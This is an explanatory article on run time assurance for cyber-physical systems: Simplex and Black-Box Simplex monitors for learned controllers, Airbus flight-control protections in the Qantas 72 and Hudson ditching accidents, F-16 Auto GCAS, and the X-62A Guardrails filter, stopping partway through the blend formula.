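# Bounding learned decisions in physical systems: hard limits that change with the operating mode, and how to explain them to operators

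## How a simple check can bound a decision that cannot be verified

Run time assurance is a way to keep a machine safe while a controller that nobody has fully verified runs it. A separate, much simpler piece of software checks the controller's commands during operation and changes any that would break a safety limit. Engineers have applied the method to aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft, walking robots and manipulator arms, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the emerging dominant approach to safety in real autonomous systems. Much of the recent interest comes from learned controllers, usually neural networks, whose decisions come from training rather than hand-written rules.

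The machines concerned are cyber-physical systems, in which computers read the physical world through sensors and act on it through actuators such as motors, valves and brakes. Examples include passenger aircraft, cooling plants and warehouse robots. Unlike a wrong figure in accounting software, which someone can correct the next day, a mistake in a cyber-physical system becomes motion or heat. A heavy vehicle keeps rolling after its software has recovered from an error, and this inertia causes much of the difficulty in bounding these systems.

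### The limits of testing

Commercial aviation requires that catastrophic failures occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a controller meets that rate, engineers would need roughly three billion flight hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to fly that many hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, since a retrained network is a different controller.

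Test hours also count only for conditions that resemble the test. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network in simulation to steer a small rover along a corridor at up to 1 m/s, and it steered the real rover consistently. When they doubled the network's output so that the rover could travel at 2 m/s, the rover began to weave from side to side, a problem that no amount of testing at 1 m/s would have revealed. It probably weaved because the network had not been trained at such speeds.

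Researchers have had some success in proving mathematically that neural network controllers are safe, but such proofs are often infeasible because the networks are large and keep changing. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, add that any verification of networks that interpret sensor data would have to be statistical. They also expect design-time checks to be insufficient for systems that keep learning, because the facts a proof assumes can change once the machine is in use. They advise limiting the influence of components that are hard to verify and checking their outputs.

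With run time assurance, engineers follow that advice by proving properties of the check instead of the network. The proof gets no harder as the network grows, and nobody has to repeat it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. A network that triggered the check every few seconds might well be safe, but it would get little done.

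### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Its original purpose had nothing to do with neural networks. Engineers wanted to try out new and complicated controllers on safety-critical machines, and to update control software while the machine was running. A learned controller now sits where the experimental one used to. In each control cycle, which often lasts a few thousandths of a second to a tenth of a second, the following happens:

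1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, e.g. its position and speed.
2. The learned controller proposes a command for that state.
3. The backup controller, a simple and trusted one, computes a command of its own. It might do no more than brake at full force.
4. The monitor, the part that decides whether a proposed command is acceptable in the present state, applies a switching rule: would the backup still be able to keep the machine within its limits after this command?
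5. If so, the proposed command goes to the actuators unchanged. If not, the backup's command goes instead.

An intervention is any time the check changes or blocks a command. The monitor, the backup and the switch between them all need proof, but the learned controller doesn't, even though it can fail in any way, including by producing no output. Neural networks often run on hardware with unpredictable delays, so the monitor that Nesti and colleagues built for one of their experiments also checks for commands that don't arrive on time.

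Designers have to settle when the learned controller gets the machine back. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the machine flip rapidly between two controllers and wear out its actuators. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until some release condition holds, such as an operator's inspection. (Blended filters avoid the abrupt switch by adjusting the command only as far as safety requires.)

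### Staying inside the limits later

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. A monitor that only checked whether the machine was currently within its limits would be useless. Hobbs and colleagues show this with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it will, whatever the driver or the computer does.

They therefore distinguish between two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no limit. The safe set is the subset from which the backup controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The safe set is forward invariant under the backup controller, meaning that a system that starts in the set at time t₀ remains in it at every later time. Its size depends on both the machine and the backup controller, so better brakes enlarge it and a poorly designed backup shrinks it.

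For example, a cart on a straight track has brakes that slow it at 1 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. At a speed of v metres per second, it travels 0.2v metres during the delay and v²/2 metres while braking, so it needs 0.2v + v²/2 metres to stop. At 2 m/s, that is 2.4 m. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s with an obstacle 1 m ahead, it has not yet broken any limit, but it is outside the safe set because it will hit the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

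The backup can stop the cart within a distance d only if 0.2v + v²/2 is no more than d. Solving for speed gives a limit that depends on distance: v = √(0.04 + 2d) − 0.2. At 1 m, the limit is about 1.2 m/s. If that limit applied everywhere, the cart would be held to 1.2 m/s even with nothing in front of it for 50 metres, yet it would still be going too fast to stop from half a metre away.

| Distance to the obstacle | Highest speed from which the cart can stop |
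|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 2.4 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 5 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 4.3 m/s |

Suppose the cart has a top speed of 3 m/s and starts 20 m from a wall at the highest speed permitted. With the distance-based limit, it can hold 3 m/s, brake at the last safe moment and stop at the wall after about 8 seconds. With the fixed limit, the same trip takes about 17 seconds.

The monitor has to check the state that the proposed command would produce as well as the current one. If it runs ten times a second and the learned controller calls for an acceleration of 1 m/s², a cart now moving at 2 m/s would be moving at 2.1 m/s by the next check and would be 0.2 m closer to the obstacle. The monitor can therefore allow the command only if the cart now has about 2.8 m of clear track, rather than the 2.4 m that its current state requires.

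The other refinement is to allow for errors in the model. If worn brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², the cart needs 2.9 m to stop from 2 m/s. The proof is still correct for the modelled cart, but the real cart runs half a metre too far. Designers can guard against this by proving the limit for a range of brake strengths and delays, though this makes the safe set smaller.

The boundary of the cart's safe set is a one-line formula, but few machines have one so simple. Methods for computing safe sets in advance work poorly with many variables and often produce sets far smaller than necessary. The alternative is to simulate, during operation, what the backup would do from the present state and check that the machine ends up somewhere harmless. A road vehicle might end at a standstill in a safe place, and a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, might end in a circle that it can fly indefinitely.

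### Black-Box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of Simplex that drops the original's need for a backup controller proved safe in advance. A standard calculation yields such a controller when the machine's behaviour and limits are linear, but there is no direct method for nonlinear machines, which has held back the wider use of Simplex. In the new version, the backup can be unproved, or even wrong, because the monitor checks each of the backup's plans before relying on it.

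The learned controller proposes its next command, and the backup controller builds a plan that starts with that command and continues with commands meant to bring the machine to safety. For the cart, the plan might be "accelerate for one cycle, then brake until stationary". The monitor simulates the plan. If the machine stays within its limits throughout, and would remain within them if the last command continued forever, the monitor replaces the stored plan with the new one. If not, or if the simulation takes too long, it keeps the old plan. The machine then carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the rest stays in memory for the next cycle. If the monitor rejects a new plan for the cart, only "brake" remains of the old one, so the cart brakes.

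The safety proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe plan in memory, and the monitor replaces that plan only with another safe one. Every command comes from the plan in memory, so the machine never leaves its limits, whatever the two controllers produce. The theorem assumes a correct monitor, an accurate model and a safe plan at the start. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy it but would be useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result, on what they call transparency. The learned controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

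Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s that all fly towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks, compressed from an earlier collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that its designers had analysed mostly for two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with its minimum separation set at 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and so disturbed their routes much less. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

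The guarantee holds for a simulation whose model matches the aircraft exactly, and any real gust of wind would use up that last half-foot of margin. Mehmood and colleagues can include uncertainty by computing all the states the machine might reach instead of a single path. They demonstrated this on seven simulated ground robots, where it took about 2 milliseconds, but not on the aircraft. Speed is also a constraint. Their laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, but simulating fifteen in turn would reduce that to less than four times.

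### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested neural networks on real hardware inside a Simplex architecture, where a monitor can switch control from the network to a simpler backup. Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that stands upright at the end of a rotating arm and falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. The backup was a textbook proportional controller. The team estimated the region from which it could recover the pole, and measured the pole's state with a number that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of that region. The monitor switches to the backup when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network only once it has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. When someone gave the pole a strong push, the network drove it towards instability, the backup took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed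 control.

The monitor checked only the present state, although the team acknowledge that a full guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left the prediction out because computing time was scarce, their estimate of the region was cautious, and they had seen no failure in extensive trials. That is a defensible engineering choice, but it means the assurance for the pendulum depends partly on testing.

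The rover's monitor used a stepped version of the cart's distance-based limit. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles ahead and to the sides. The backup capped the speed at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was in the outermost of three zones, and at 1 m/s when one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the innermost zone, the backup stopped the rover, and an operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. The team sent the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's output. The caps limited the rover's speed near the walls, and it finished the course without a stop.

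These are individual runs in one laboratory's corridors, with speed caps that the team found by trial. They show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it would fail. The team kept the side zones small because, in a corridor about two metres wide, larger ones would have caused many needless stops.

### Hard limits, soft limits and modes

The rover's innermost zone triggers a hard stop, which halts the action or the machine instead of adjusting the command. In the outer zones, the rover slows down but keeps going, possibly without anyone noticing. After a hard stop, a person often has to intervene before work can resume.

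A hard limit is a bound that neither the learned controller nor the operator can exceed while it is active. They can exceed a soft limit, but they incur a penalty or have to confirm first. The cart's stopping-distance rule has to be hard. A 1 m/s speed limit to save the battery can be soft, with a penalty for going faster in the learned controller's training. Designers cannot build a safe set on soft limits, because a proof that assumes a bound fails once the controller or operator exceeds it.

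Many limits also depend on what the machine is doing. A mode is a named operating condition, such as transit, docking or free cooling, with its own permitted actions and limits. The cart must never touch anything in transit, but it has to touch the charging station to recharge, so a docking mode must permit contact there, perhaps at no more than 0.1 m/s. The distance-based limit changes smoothly as the cart moves, whereas a change of mode replaces the whole set of limits at once. A cart that entered docking mode at 2 m/s would immediately exceed the speed limit and need about two seconds to slow down enough, so designers need a rule for when the mode can change.

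### Two questions about people

The mathematics does not settle what happens to the people around the machine. One especially hard question is how to explain a hard stop. An operator who finds the cart motionless in an apparently empty aisle can wait, restart it, or try to override the limit or the intervention. To choose sensibly, the operator has to know which limit caused the stop and whether the obstacle was real.

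The other question is what to do with a requested constraint, a limit that a person using or supervising the system asks for beyond those its designers built in. Suppose a supervisor wants the cart never to brake harder than 0.5 m/s² because it carries glassware. Adding this limit without a new calculation would make the cart more dangerous, even though the request sounds cautious. It would raise the stopping distance at 2 m/s from 2.4 m to 4.4 m and make every speed in the table above unsafe.

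The questions of how to explain hard stops and how to handle requested constraints both have roots in the *Assured Autonomy* report, which more than 100 researchers worked on for a year, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020). Topcu and colleagues write in the report that users need a mental model of why a system makes its decisions so that they can judge when to override it, which is the reason to explain hard stops. The link to requested constraints is looser. The report poses the problem of turning human goals into specifications, and of passing people's knowledge of a setting to the machine during design. A requested constraint raises the same problem once the machine is in service, when the person asking may know far more about the building or the cargo than is built into the software.

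The reports of a June 2019 US government workshop on AI and cybersecurity, reproduced in Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Workshop* (2020), call for bounds specific to each field, such as upper and lower limits on a temperature system under AI control. They also call for users to be able to understand, for instance, that a network connection went dead in response to a suspected attack. The participants thought automatic lockdowns were tolerable while AI had a limited role, but that in an electricity grid the same precaution could be too disruptive or dangerous.

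The participants considered how to turn a leader's intent, written as an order in ordinary language, into a form that an automated defence system can act on. In their example, the system might have to leave a dormant intruder alone because removing it would do more harm than the attack. They also foresaw cases in which the machine is right and the human analyst disagrees, and regarded resolving such conflicts in real time, with ambiguous information, as an open research problem.

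## Limits placed on pilots: Airbus flight-control laws and automatic ground collision avoidance

Run time assurance works the same way whatever proposes the commands, and engineers have bounded human pilots for far longer than neural networks. In the Airbus A320, which US regulators approved in December 1988, computers prevent pilots from stalling the aircraft. Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have carried software that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Neither system contains a learned component, but both have a long service record, and official investigators have reconstructed two Airbus accidents almost second by second.

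### The three Airbus control laws

An Airbus pilot steers with a sidestick. It has no mechanical link to the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up and down. Computers read the stick's position and send electrical signals to hydraulic actuators, an arrangement known as fly-by-wire. The rule that relates the pilot's input to the aircraft's response is a control law, and there are three of them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the version on the A330, a larger relative of the A320, in *In-flight upset* (2011):

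| Control law | When it applies | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | In ordinary operation | Stalls, extreme pitch or bank, excessive speed, and manoeuvres that overload the structure |
| Alternate | After certain failures, or combinations of failures, in the flight controls or related systems | Only some of these: the stall protection is gone, and other protections follow different rules |
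| Direct | After further failures of the redundant systems | None of these: the control surfaces simply move in proportion to the stick and pedals |

The stall protection played a part in both accidents below. A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, beyond which lift falls rapidly and the wing stalls. An A330 normally cruises at an angle of attack of 2° or 3°.

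In its 2010 report on US Airways flight 1549, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains how the protection works on the A320. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, the stick's position sets the angle directly. If the pilot lets go, the angle returns to the threshold. If the pilot pulls all the way back, the angle rises towards the highest value allowed but not beyond it. A pilot who suddenly has to climb over a ridge can therefore pull all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall.

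In normal law, the maximum angle of attack is a hard limit, and the airspeed scale shows pilots how close they are to it. Three coloured strips mark the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above the stall, the speed at which the protection becomes active, and the speed that corresponds to the maximum angle. The strips move as the aircraft's weight and flap setting change, so they show the current limit.

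Each control law is a mode with its own limits, and the system selects the law based on the condition of its computers and sensors rather than the task in hand. According to the ATSB, the system reverts to a lower law when it can no longer provide the protections reliably enough. The reasoning is that a limit enforced using bad data may be worse than no limit. The drawback is that pilots lose the protection just when they are busy with a failure.

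When an A330 drops into alternate law, a caution appears on the central warning display with the words "PROT LOST", and amber crosses should appear on the main flight displays. In direct law, a further message prompts the pilots to trim the aircraft by hand, i.e. to adjust the tail so that they don't have to hold the stick off-centre. (Alternate law has two variants of its own, as *Flight Control Laws*, an online reference article, points out.)

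### Qantas flight 72: a protection acting on false data

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The ATSB traced the cause to one of three units that supply flight data to the control computers. The unit had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, and marked many of them as valid. Many of the spikes probably arose because the unit labelled the value of one quantity as another.

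The computers had a good deal of protection against false readings. Each of the three units had its own angle-of-attack sensor, and the computers checked the three values against each other 25 times a second. For most measurements they used the median, so that one bad value could do no harm. For angle of attack, however, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2. Sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, and if the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1 on the left. To keep spikes out of the average, Airbus had added these rules:

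1. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and ignored new readings.
2. If the discrepancy lasted longer than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, they took one fresh average without comparing it against the third sensor, and without limiting how far it could jump from the old value. They then went back to normal.

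These rules handled a single spike, a steady drift or a permanent jump, but not two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the second spike was present at the one moment when the computers accepted a reading unchecked. On flight 72, the true angle was 2.3° and the false reading was 50.6°, so the computers used their average, about 26°.

The average of the wild reading and a good one was high enough to trigger the stall protection. Had it exceeded 30°, the aircraft would have switched to alternate law, which would have removed that protection.

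The stall protection moved the elevators 4° in the nose-down direction, and a second mechanism, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added another 6°. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but it did not affect pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the acceleration reached −0.8 g, enough to throw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

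This aircraft was not close to stalling, but the protection responded as it should to one that was about to stall. The safety proofs described earlier have the same weakness, because the backup can itself be the hazard if the monitor works with the wrong state.

### What the crew could learn from the cockpit

The crew had no good way to find out what had happened. ATSB lists 22 warnings, cautions and flags from the flight, none of which indicated that a protection had moved the elevators. Several concerned the flight control computers, which had no relevant physical fault. Each computer has two channels that check each other, and they disagreed because they sampled the false data at slightly different moments. A caution about the faulty unit's air data appeared only half an hour after the first pitch-down.

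The aircraft entered alternate law during the second pitch-down, because two computers had become ineligible to run normal law and the third had shut down. The crew saw the caution for alternate law, but they also noticed that the automatic trim had stopped working, which normally happens in direct law, and concluded that they were in direct law. The prompt to trim by hand did not appear, because at that time it was shown only in direct law. The crew did not remember seeing the amber crosses, although Airbus found no technical reason for them to be missing. Airbus has since redesigned the trim message.

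Meanwhile, caution messages kept scrolling, and the crew could not silence the false stall and overspeed warnings. They phoned the airline's maintenance centre in Sydney. Staff there noticed that the fault messages had one data unit in common, but they had no action to recommend. They later suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, which did not affect the warnings. The captain flew by hand to the nearest suitable airport, descending cautiously in case the nose dropped again, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

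The computers could have reported which protection had acted and on what reading, though they could not have reported that the reading was false, since they had accepted it. The A330, like most aircraft, did not display the angle of attack. A message that the stall protection had responded to an angle of attack of 26° would have looked wrong to any pilot in level cruise. It would have come too late to prevent the first injuries, but it might have helped the crew and the maintenance centre identify the faulty unit.

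This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Certification rules called for a failure of this severity to occur less than once in 10 million flight hours, so the design met the standard despite the flaw. Peer reviews, a formal safety assessment and extensive simulation had all missed it. Airbus then redesigned the calculation so that incorrect data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to the ATSB's notice on the safety issue.

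The original design reduced the possible damage by making the limit depend on the phase of flight, which kept false interventions out of the phase in which they would have been most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the high reading persisted for two seconds. Since the computers rejected a unit after one second of disagreement, spikes from one unit could not trigger the protection there. The second mechanism worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted, so it could not act during an approach to land. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

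### US Airways flight 1549: a limit the captain had not been taught about

On 15 January 2009, an A320 leaving New York's LaGuardia airport struck a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and boats rescued everyone on board. The stall protection was active for the last 150 feet of the descent and reduced the aircraft's response to the captain's final command.

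Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. The captain gradually pulled the stick back below 100 feet and had it fully back in the last 50 feet. The NTSB found that the flight control computers reduced the effect of this input. The aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, although the maximum for its weight and flap setting was 17.5°.

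*Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a pilots' forum discussion, quotes the NTSB's performance study on the reason. In protection mode, the control law damps phugoids, slow oscillations in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. In the last seven seconds, the nose rose from 9.5° to 11°, then settled back to 9.5°, even though the stick was fully back for the final two. One contributor asks why the damping operates so close to the ground, when the aircraft will touch down before a phugoid can develop. The question is fair, because the A330's two-second rule below 500 feet shows that Airbus could make a protection behave differently near the ground.

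It is less clear how much the attenuation mattered. The Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, states flatly that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB gives more weight to speed. For most of the descent the aircraft was at or slightly below the lowest recommended speed, and in the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below, though the captain believed he was keeping safely above it. Flying slowly raised the angle of attack, made the flare harder and increased the rate of descent at touchdown. The protection would not have activated at the speed given in the emergency checklist, but the crew had no time to reach that part of the checklist.

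The NTSB also credits the protection with letting the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. In simulator trials of the ditching, pilots who knew what to expect met Airbus's touchdown targets only once in 12 attempts. The unused 3.5° therefore doesn't show that a better landing was achievable.

Pilots had little chance to learn about the feature. Airbus's operating manual described how the stick sets the angle of attack in protection mode, so pilots would reasonably expect full back stick to give the maximum angle. Airbus's training curricula did not cover the features that could weaken the response. The NTSB recommended that operators of Airbus aircraft add this information to their ground-school training.

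The captain also had little help in noticing the low speed. The coloured strips on the airspeed scale were correct, but he was looking for somewhere to land, and by his own account his attention had narrowed. The A320 has no device that shakes or pushes the stick to signal low speed. It has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it, and 15 of those sounded between 300 feet and the water. The low-speed warning is also off below 100 feet. The ditching checklist included a step to silence the ground-proximity alerts, but the crew was using the checklist for the failure of both engines, which did not.

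No message could have helped the captain in the last two seconds. An explanation of this limit would have been useful in training, years earlier, or perhaps a minute earlier, when a low-speed warning might have led him to lower the nose.

### How Auto GCAS works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented, distracted or overloaded. Such accidents account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. NASA, Lockheed Martin and the laboratory spent nearly three decades developing the system.

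The aircraft finds its position by GPS and carries a digital map of terrain heights. Software continuously predicts the aircraft's trajectory and compares it with a profile of the ground ahead. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how an autopilot takes over the instant the predicted trajectory touches that profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft abruptly upright, then pulls up at a nominal 5 g until the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain.

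In terms of the Simplex architecture, the pilot is the unverified controller, the comparison with the terrain is the monitor, and the roll and pull-up are the backup. The prediction has to allow for the recovery, just as the monitor on the cart allows for the cart's stopping distance.

The designers ranked their goals in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that put preventing collisions first would begin its recoveries early and interrupt many manoeuvres that were under control. A needless 5 g pull-up can also be dangerous in itself, for instance when another aircraft is directly above. Every landing ends with the trajectory meeting the ground, so a system of this kind also needs a condition under which it does not intervene.

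Acting at the last instant largely reconciles the second and third goals, because the system does not intervene until the pilot has used up all the room that a competent pilot would use.

Defence Blog reports that Auto GCAS acts without pilot input but that the pilot can override it. It is therefore less strict than the Airbus stall protection in normal law when the pilot is conscious, but it is a hard limit for an unconscious pilot, who cannot override it.

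### A rescue in 2016, and the record since

In May 2016, a trainee pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" shortly before 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the trainee to recover. At about the time of his third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the average speed of the fall.

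The trainee told Thuloweit that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming up very fast and started to pull. The system had already activated, and his action did not conflict with the autopilot's because both were aimed at the same recovery.

On an undated page, AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest official count. An earlier AFRL article, written before the summer of 2022, gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed rescue in July 2020, so the higher count is more recent. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions, but this rate was not measured in service.

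The count is impressive, but it leaves out unneeded recoveries, which matter most to the first two design goals. Thuloweit mentions that the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base was also testing fixes for problems that had come up in the field, but gives no details.

There is less evidence about whether pilots trust the system than about whether it saves them. The instructor from the 2016 flight called it "definitely a valuable system" and stressed the testing done to make sure it won't interfere with what pilots are trying to do, which is the second design goal. Both men said that their squadron briefs its pilots on what the system does. But one of them had been saved by it, the other had watched the rescue, and an Air Force public affairs office published their remarks, so their enthusiasm doesn't show how a pilot would feel after an unnecessary pull-up.

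### Does acting at the last moment remove the need to explain?

Auto GCAS suggests an attractive argument for not explaining interventions to the operator. If a system intervenes only when any competent operator would already have acted, every intervention has the same obvious cause. The pilot can see the ground, and gets control back when the manoeuvre ends seconds later. There is hardly anything to explain, and a message would only take up attention that the pilot needs for flying.

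The 2016 rescue fits this well, but Qantas flight 72 is a serious counterexample. There, too, the computers acted only when a stall appeared imminent, and the first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. But the pilots couldn't see the supposed danger. They could have spotted a mountain through the window, but they had no display of the angle of attack. They spent the next 50 minutes worrying that the aircraft would pitch down again. Late intervention therefore makes an explanation unnecessary only if the operator can confirm the hazard independently. A false alarm leaves no hazard to confirm, so even Auto GCAS would need an explanation in that case. A pilot whose F-16 pulled up over flat desert would want to know whether the map or the GPS position was wrong before flying low again.

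Flight 1549 is a counterexample of another kind. The limit acted in the final seconds, when there was no time to explain anything, and the captain still needed to know about it beforehand. I.e. a late intervention can shift the explanation to training and to the debriefing without making it any less necessary. (Simulator experiments have since tested what operators gain from explanations given during the task.)

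Many systems can't wait as long as an F-16 before intervening, because the last moment for recovery depends on how hard the machine can manoeuvre. An aircraft diving at 30° and a constant 200 m/s loses about 130 m of height before it is level if it pulls 5 g, and about 350 m if it pulls 2.5 g, the top of the A330's normal operating range. An airliner would therefore have to begin its recovery about two seconds sooner, even before allowing for its slower roll. A pilot is more likely to still be in control that much earlier, and to have a reason for being there, so more of the interventions will come as a surprise.

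Poor information about the hazard has a similar effect. AFRL has developed a combined system, Auto ICAS, that prevents both ground and mid-air collisions. It too manoeuvres at the last possible instant, so that pilots can still practise close combat. To wait that long, it needs each aircraft to send its position and speed to the others over a fast, encrypted data link, because aircraft, unlike terrain, can turn. According to AFRL, the collision-avoidance software was ready, but no suitable link was available for operational use. Without one, the system would have to assume that the other aircraft might be anywhere within a wider region, and start to avoid it earlier.

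Some emergencies cannot be resolved by a brief manoeuvre. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, fitted to some light aircraft, flies to an airport and lands without a pilot. AIN's *Emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency, on a twin turboprop that landed near Denver. The system engaged automatically when the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the air inside has become, rose past a safe level. Waiting until the last moment would not work here, because the pilots may pass out long before the aircraft is in danger of hitting anything, and a descent and landing take many minutes.

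Both pilots had in fact put on oxygen masks and were conscious throughout. They had to decide whether to take back control, and they chose to let the system finish the flight because they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming. A pilot in that position needs to know where the aircraft is going, what it will do next and how to regain control, most of which an F-16 pilot doesn't need to know during a three-second pull-up.

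## Flight tests of a blended safety filter on the X-62A jet

Auto GCAS takes full control from the pilot for a few seconds and then returns it, whereas a newer system called Guardrails takes control gradually. As the aircraft nears a limit, Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, and the backup's share grows until it makes up the whole command. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the system and flew it in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controllers. As far as they know, nobody had flown a filter of this type on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. Learned controllers also fly the X-62A, so filtering their commands is an obvious next use for Guardrails.

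### Control barrier functions

The method starts with a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive within the limits, zero at a limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, h is the altitude minus 18,700. With several limits, h is the smallest of their values, so it is positive only when the aircraft is within every limit. The values need comparable scales, because a foot of height and a foot of distance from a boundary are not equally urgent. For geofences, the virtual boundaries around the permitted airspace, the team converted distance into a time to collision.

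Such a function is a control barrier function if, in every state within the limits, some available command stops h from falling too fast. In the simplest version, h may fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. If that multiple is 0.1 per second, a vehicle 1,000 m from a wall may approach it at up to 100 m/s, and one 100 m away at up to 10 m/s. The gap closes more and more slowly and never reaches zero. Most filters of this type solve a small optimisation problem in each control cycle to find the acceptable command closest to the proposed one.

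The condition "in every state" is hard to meet for aircraft. A jet flying at 200 m/s straight at a geofence 1,000 m away has a positive h, but no command can stop it from crossing, because even a 4 g turn at that speed has a radius of more than 1,000 m. Like the car two feet from the wall, the jet is within its limits but outside the safe set. An aircraft model has too many variables for designers to compute that set in advance.

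### The backup-set method

Guardrails simulates a recovery during flight to check whether one is possible. The backup manoeuvre on the X-62A is a level 180-degree turn, left or right, whichever is shorter. The turn takes the aircraft away from a geofence and holds its height, so it works for geofences, floors and ceilings.

From the present state x, the software simulates the turn over a fixed period of T seconds. It takes the smallest value of h along the simulated path, and a second value, h_b, which is zero or more if the turn is complete by the end. The lower of the two is the recovery margin, m:

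m(x) = min { the smallest h(φ(θ, x)) for θ between 0 and T, h_b(φ(T, x)) }

Here φ(θ, x) is the state the aircraft would reach after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. If m is zero or more, the aircraft could begin the turn now and finish it without breaking a limit. The states for which this is true make up the safe set. Singletary and colleagues call the set implicit because nobody has to write down its boundary. The software only has to compute whether the present state is inside the set, and by how much.

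The margin can be much smaller than h. Suppose a jet flying at 200 m/s makes its backup turn at a 45° bank. The radius of the turn is v²/(g tan 45°), or about 4.1 km. If the jet is flying straight at a geofence 5 km away, the turn brings it to within 0.9 km of the fence, or slightly closer once the time needed to roll is included. If it is flying parallel to the fence at the same distance, turning away brings it no closer, so the margin is the full 5 km. A pilot can therefore get much closer to a geofence when flying along it than when flying towards it.

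Black-Box Simplex also simulates a backup plan in each cycle but uses only a yes-or-no result, whereas Guardrails uses the size of the margin to set how much of the pilot's command to let through.

### How the blend works

The command that goes to the aircraft is a weighted average:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = exp(−β · max(0, m))

The weight λ is the backup's share, and β is a positive number that the designers choose. Far inside the safe set, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, m is 0 and λ is 1.

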